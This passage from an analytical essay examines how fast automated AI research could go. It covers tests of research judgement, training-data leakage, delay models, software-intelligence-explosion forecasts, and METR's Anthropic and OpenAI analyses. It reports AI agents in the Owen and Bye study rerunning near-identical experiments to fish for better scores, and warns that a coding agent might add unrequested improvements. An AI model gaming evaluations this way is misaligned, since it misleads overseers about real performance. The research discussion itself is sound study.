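Judging ideas by such scores becomes more circular when AI models also train on them. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) trained a small model to predict a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it built on, rewarding predictions that resembled the real insight. A second AI model, trained to predict which abstracts will collect more citations, ranked the trained model's ideas above the untrained version's 68% of the time. This shows that the ideas came to look more like successful papers, but not that they would produce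 better results if tried. The model also received the right earlier papers to combine, and finding those may be most of the work.

One could reward surprise instead. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) treats a paper as unusual, and possibly important, when a language model has difficulty predicting its text. This at least gives unfashionable ideas a chance of being noticed. But false claims can be surprising too, and measuring a paper's eventual impact by citations again favours popular work.

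### A test that could separate the causes

In a better test, a system would judge real ideas from a past year, using only what people knew then and the experiments they could have run. This requires a model trained on nothing written after that year, a list of ideas that includes the forgotten failures, and a fixed experimental budget. For 2014, the list could include attention, then a few months old, and mixtures of experts, then 23 years old, among hundreds of now-forgotten methods.

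The test has to include failures in realistic numbers, or the system could do well by approving everything. In the invented field used earlier, 10 of 1,000 ideas were important, and promising early results came from 8 of those 10 and 99 of the others. If a laboratory can afford large runs for 20 ideas, a random selection would include 0.2 important ones on average, and a random selection from the promising ideas would include 1.5. A system that picked 20 ideas and included six of the important ones would have shown skill. But with only ten important ideas to find, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the test would have to cover several years and fields.

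The budget could be 100 training runs the size of AlexNet's, or 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly less than TasteVal allows. A second version of the test that allowed no experiments would show how much the system learned from reading and how much from experimenting.

The testers should score the ideas by experiment rather than by citations, which can reflect fashion. They would run each idea at a larger scale, once with the other methods of 2014 and once with the best later additions, and measure the compute-equivalent gain. If an idea works with the methods of 2014, and the frozen system spots it on its small budget when researchers of the time did not, neglect is a good explanation for the delay. If an idea works only with the later additions, the delay was unavoidable, and missing the idea should not count against the system. If the gain appears only in the large runs, the testers should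 check whether the system detected a trend in its small ones.

This scoring is affordable. Two runs of 10²⁰ FLOP for each of 200 ideas come to 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $70,000 at 40% of an H100's maximum speed and $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use. Old methods may run less efficiently on new chips, and preparing 200 fair implementations would probably cost more than the computing. Some ideas would also need larger runs before their gains became visible.

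The hardest part of such a test is keeping out knowledge of what happened later. Restricting a system to literature from before a cutoff date is not enough, because a model trained in 2026 has already learned that attention succeeded. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which generates research ideas from literature restricted in this way, asked five models about ten papers published after the cutoff. It found no reliable recall but warned that some knowledge may have remained. *InquiTree* (2026) found that agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests the risk is real, though newer papers could also be harder in other ways.

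Some models have a genuine cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web pages from that year or earlier. These models learn by filling in hidden words, which makes them useful for comparing texts but not for planning experiments. Other researchers have used much older text to train models that can write. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event that came after its cutoff, its training data must include later text. A model that recalls no such events may still have been trained on later text, such as a modern book about an earlier event.

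It is also hard to show that a cutoff worked just by measuring how well the model predicts later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model trained on text up to 1840 and tested on histories written later. Accounts of later years were harder for the model to predict, as they should be if the cutoff worked. But they were also harder for other models of older Chinese, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test.

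A model limited to text from 2014 or earlier would have far less to learn from than current models, so it might fail because it is weak, even if the good ideas could have been recognised. The testers could divide the work as TasteVal does and let a modern Coder run the experiments. The Coder would need close supervision, since it might add a better way of setting the starting weights without being asked and make an idea from 1991 look more promising than it could have at the time.

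### The closest attempts so far

Researchers have tried parts of this test on very recent ideas, for which it is easy to find models that have not seen the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access. The task was to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO appeared after both models' training data ended.

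Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading and 15% after corrections, mainly for how much the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models have since overtaken both, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

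The comparison is also demanding because it uses a paper already known to be a success. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good, and their failures are not in the record. The experiment tests whether a system can produce one particular kind of success, which is different from picking the good ideas out of a list.

Testing on unpublished work avoids the leak altogether. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, before either was public. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Two papers give only a first indication, and authors may prefer their own way of answering. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests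 an easier step, in which AI models try to work out a paper's idea from its reference list alone. Several different models that criticised one another's suggestions did much better than a single model, even on papers that appeared after late March 2026. However, the single models did not get the same number of attempts or the same compute.

Owen and Bye also ran their task on newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, though it was still below the original method's. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

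## From the cause of a delay to the speed of automated research

Even an AI system with excellent judgement would shorten some delays much more than others. Take an invented idea that needed ten years to catch on. The field lost n of those years to neglect and slow human effort, m years to waiting for complementary advances, and c years to waiting for compute it could afford. Suppose automated researchers get through the neglect and effort ten times faster, produce the complementary advances twice as fast, and cannot hurry the arrival of compute. Then

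new delay = n/10 + m/2 + c

A ten-year delay made up of seven years of neglect, one year of waiting for another advance and two years of waiting for compute shrinks to 0.7 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.2 years. If the ten years instead consist of one year of neglect, five years of waiting for other advances and four years of waiting for compute, the delay shrinks only to 0.1 + 2.5 + 4 = 6.6 years.

### Which assumption matters most

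Doubling each speed in turn shows how much depends on it.

| Assumption | Split of 7, 1 and 2 years | Split of 1, 5 and 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.20 years | 6.60 years |
| Neglect and effort 20 times faster instead of 10 | 2.85 years | 6.55 years |
| Complementary advances 4 times faster instead of 2 | 2.95 years | 5.35 years |
| Wait for compute cut in half | 2.20 years | 4.60 years |

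The tenfold speed-up is the boldest of these assumptions, but doubling it saves only 0.35 years with the first split and 0.05 with the second. Even if automated researchers removed neglect altogether, the delays would still be 2.5 and 6.5 years. The wait for compute matters most in both columns. The split matters more than any of the speeds, since changing it alone raises the delay from 3.2 years to 6.6. Each year that a historian attributes to compute instead of neglect adds 0.9 years to the automated delay. This attribution is easy to get wrong, because the date when an ordinary laboratory could first have afforded the work can be uncertain. For AlexNet, it falls anywhere from 2004 to 2011, depending mainly on how many full-size attempts the work needed.

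The formula has no separate term for gains that small experiments do not show. The time lost to them counts as effort if a few runs at different sizes would have revealed the trend, and as waiting for compute if not. Suppose that in the second split, three of the four years of waiting for compute passed only because laboratories ran a single small test and gave up. Those three years would then count as effort and shrink tenfold, and the delay would fall from 6.6 years to 3.9.

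The twofold speed-up for complementary advances is also an average, and those advances range from a formula like max(x, 0) to the strong language model that reinforcement learning needed.

Adding up the parts of a delay is correct only if each cause began after the previous one ended, and causes often overlap. If a field ignored an idea for ten years, and nobody could have afforded to make it work for the first eight, removing the neglect still leaves a delay of eight years, whereas a historian who saw only the neglect would have predicted one year.

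### Patel's case that AI research can be scored

Automated researchers can overcome neglect quickly only if they can tell when a method works. Patel thinks they can, because of AI's recent record in mathematics. In 2023 a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that such systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that the system solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do.

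Cindy Wu answered on X that someone must define a metric before a system can improve on it. A useful metric has to stay meaningful under heavy optimisation, and building one takes data and practice environments. Wu thinks that most of the work of creating general AI is turning vague goals into formal ones that a system cannot game, and that Patel skips this work by assuming that AI will automate the data.

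Patel first replies that good metrics exist. Besides the error on held-out text, he suggests measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a system trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity. He gives reasoning models as another example of a method that works on many tasks. Companies first debugged these models on school mathematics and simple programming.

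His second point is that machine learning researchers can improve the data themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report a supporting observation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: many past improvements to training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

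### What the held-out error would have missed

The history of reasoning models gives Wu's objection some support. Before their later training, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o3, which reasons first, had about the same error on unseen text. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An automated search that kept only changes that lowered the error on unseen text would have had no reason to keep reinforcement learning, the method behind one of the largest recent advances.

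Jared Kaplan, whose team at OpenAI published the mistaken rule for sizing language models in 2020, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the held-out error an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

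Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress this leaves out. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with the same held-out error, scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something the error does not measure. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

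Patel's other metrics would have detected the progress made by reasoning models, but each has weaknesses as a guide for a search. Every language model of 2017 would have scored zero on open mathematical problems, so a researcher could not have used the count to tell which of two methods was slightly better. A company could also undermine a test on unfamiliar video games by training its system on thousands of games until no new one was really unfamiliar.

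Patel is probably right about what happens after an advance. Once someone had trained a reasoning model, its test scores made the gain obvious, and DeepSeek matched o1 within four months. Wu's objection applies before the advance, when someone has to decide that correct answers are worth optimising even though the usual measure of progress does not improve. Good metrics should therefore shorten the recognition lag more than the discovery lag.

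### Erdil and Kokotajlo on fixed compute

A *software intelligence explosion* is runaway AI progress driven by better algorithms while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems. Patel expects something close to this, with AI systems that are good at machine learning research making as much progress in a single year as that between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

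*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion of the idea between two forecasters in November 2026. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a software intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. He argues that it would require AI systems to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data ever more efficiently. The loop of self-improvement would also have to continue through many orders of magnitude, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that it would. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

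Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. Current systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects faster research to remove this weakness and others fairly quickly.

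Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to produce the missing advances in the ten-year example themselves, while Erdil doubts that they can keep doing so for long without more chips and data. But both think the chance of this is high enough that governments need a plan.

### Davidson's correction

Forecasters often try to settle such disagreements with a number called r, which measures the returns to research on algorithms:

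r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a laboratory can achieve with a given amount of training compute. The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms act as extra research effort. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1 because good ideas become harder to find faster than the systems improve.

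Scale-dependent improvements can make r look too high, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A company might invent a method when its training runs are small, then use a thousand times more compute and find that the method saves far more. If the company counts the whole saving as algorithmic progress, it credits its researchers with an increase that came from buying chips. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay almost constant, so new methods would not get this boost.

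Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The apparent gain in efficiency is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

To hold compute fixed, the company should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. This model is weaker than the real 2026 model, and the old methods could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The corrected gain is therefore 2.5.

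How much that correction matters depends on how close r is to 1. If research inputs doubled over the year, r falls from log(3.3) ÷ log(2), or 1.74, to 1.32, and the forecast is still an explosion. If inputs tripled, r falls from 1.10 to 0.83, which is below 1, so the forecast is no longer an explosion.

Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Once a company adopts a method, the method becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Any later growth in its advantage no longer counts as new progress, so compute can inflate the gain only between one measurement and the next. The hypothetical method from the earlier example shows how much the interval matters, since its gain rose from 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations to 4 at 10²⁵.

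| Growth in compute between measurements | How much it inflates the method's gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold, over several years | 117% |
| Threefold, over one year | 13% |
| 1.3-fold, over three months | 3% |

The argument is sound for a company that keeps such records. Outsiders usually have to estimate r from published models that are years apart, where the inflation is much larger. Forethought calculates from the work of Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of language-model training rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 including the growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which would roughly halve an estimate of r. Davidson asks companies to publish measurements at fixed compute so that outsiders no longer have to guess.

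### Whether growing compute led researchers to the methods

Davidson's correction removes the extra value that compute gives a method after its discovery, but not any help that compute gave in discovering it. If researchers noticed the best methods only because their experiments kept getting larger, a year of research with fixed compute would produce fewer of them, and even a careful calculation from past data would overestimate r.

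Forethought thinks larger experiments did help in this way, but adds that this could move a forecast in either direction. Each new level of compute may make new methods discoverable, so if an explosion began after companies had reached 10³² operations per training run, automated researchers might find many algorithms that nobody can detect today.

Josephson concludes from the same pattern that a shortage of compute could hold back a software intelligence explosion. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms, with individual gains of 10 to 50 times or more. He argues that the speed of any explosion therefore depends on how easily AI systems can find more such advances. But almost all the examples he found were the transformer and designs derived from it, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to the next ten years.

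Josephson's example of progress under a shortage of chips is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours on the more powerful H100. Josephson notes that DeepSeek gained most from methods that work best at scale. These include mixture-of-experts, which Google researchers had made practical in 2017. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that a company with few chips can use such methods, but weaker evidence that it could have discovered them.

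Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also warn that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power and capital may slow this growth. They measure each influence as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With compute and human labour held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

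a + (b × d) > 1

Here a is the effect of current algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, and it is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. b is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and d is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 1.5 for d, the total, a + bd, is 1.15 and progress accelerates. If too few chips are available for experiments, capable systems spend more time waiting for results, which might lower d to 1.0 and the total to 0.9.

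Cunningham and colleagues then put rough real-world figures into their model. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised it by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 4.0-fold at the required rate and 2.4-fold at the estimated rate. They add that the estimate is very uncertain and that the gain per point has recently been rising, so the condition could soon be met.

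One of their figures is evidence against the idea that algorithmic progress comes almost entirely from larger training runs. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The target stayed the same, so growth in compute cannot have inflated this gain. Larger experiments may still have helped researchers find some of the improvements, but the improvements work in a model that is tiny by today's standards.

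### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI already speeds up AI research. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

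| Measure | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times as fast |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

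If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, each year AI added about as much progress as 0.7 years at the old rate, and other causes added about as much as 0.2 years. METR considers the 80% share very uncertain and thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Patel quotes figures from Anthropic that fit this caution. The company reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The acceleration began in autumn 2025, so if AI caused the first months of it, it did so only by assisting people.

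*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread the blogger has continued since that year, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second doubling in the rate of progress, the best models overall should have sped up a second time, but they did not. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and METR mistook the result for the effect of AI assistance.

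The earlier acceleration is well supported. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. But a similar acceleration a year later can have a different cause, and METR saw internal evidence that might distinguish the two explanations. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

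dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A one-time gain from a larger model or from reinforcement learning should leave progress at its new speed, while growing help from AI should keep increasing the speed. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

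### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the held-out error of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that companies should use this error as a shared measure for safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure, called *log-perplexity*, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

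METR's analysis came two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

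The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary events can explain most of this. *gw's Shortform* points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have used the additional chips it had accumulated in the meantime for several bigger training runs in quick succession. This would produce a sharp bend in the curve even if AI had contributed nothing.

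The older scores are consistent with this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the recent rate looks fast partly because the earlier one was slow. If the company had put its improvements into models as it found them, the same total fall in loss would have averaged about 0.05 a year since late 2022. The rate since February is about three times that, which is still a clear acceleration.

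Pachocki's chart does not show how much compute each model used, so it cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Training on more code would also lower the loss on code without making a model much better at anything else.

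Two broader measures of capability also show no sudden change to match the fall in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that the loss does not capture this difference. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note containing it less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, abilities do not necessarily grow seven times as fast when the loss falls seven times as fast.

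### Ideas too slow for a one-year measurement

If METR is right about Anthropic, AI already helps where an experiment produces a clear result within hours or days. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, similar to the 40-hour problems in TasteVal. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

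None of this tests the recognition of slow ideas, because the acceleration has lasted only about a year. In the ten-year example, automation makes the whole process 3.1 times as fast with the first split and 1.5 times as fast with the second. METR would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, a range that includes the second speed and stops just short of the first. The comparison is also loose, because a company can double its rate of improvement by sooner finishing projects it already believes in, without reviving any neglected ideas.

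Waiting for new ideas to mature would take a long time. Suppose a method published in late 2025 would have taken ten years to catch on without automated research. With automated research, it would catch on in early 2029 if the first split is right and in mid-2032 if the second is.

Looking at old ideas could give an answer much sooner. If a method from 1995 or 2010 failed only because people ignored it, the compute and complementary advances it needs already exist. An automated researcher that reads old papers and reruns their experiments should be able to revive it within months. If neglect was common, AI companies should already be adopting old methods unusually often.

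Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced. Adding the year each underlying idea was first published would show whether AI systems are reviving old ideas. Many revived methods would be strong evidence of past neglect, but a small number would be harder to interpret, because the systems may share the field's biases and never try the old ideas. Companies would therefore also need to record which old methods their systems tested and the results.
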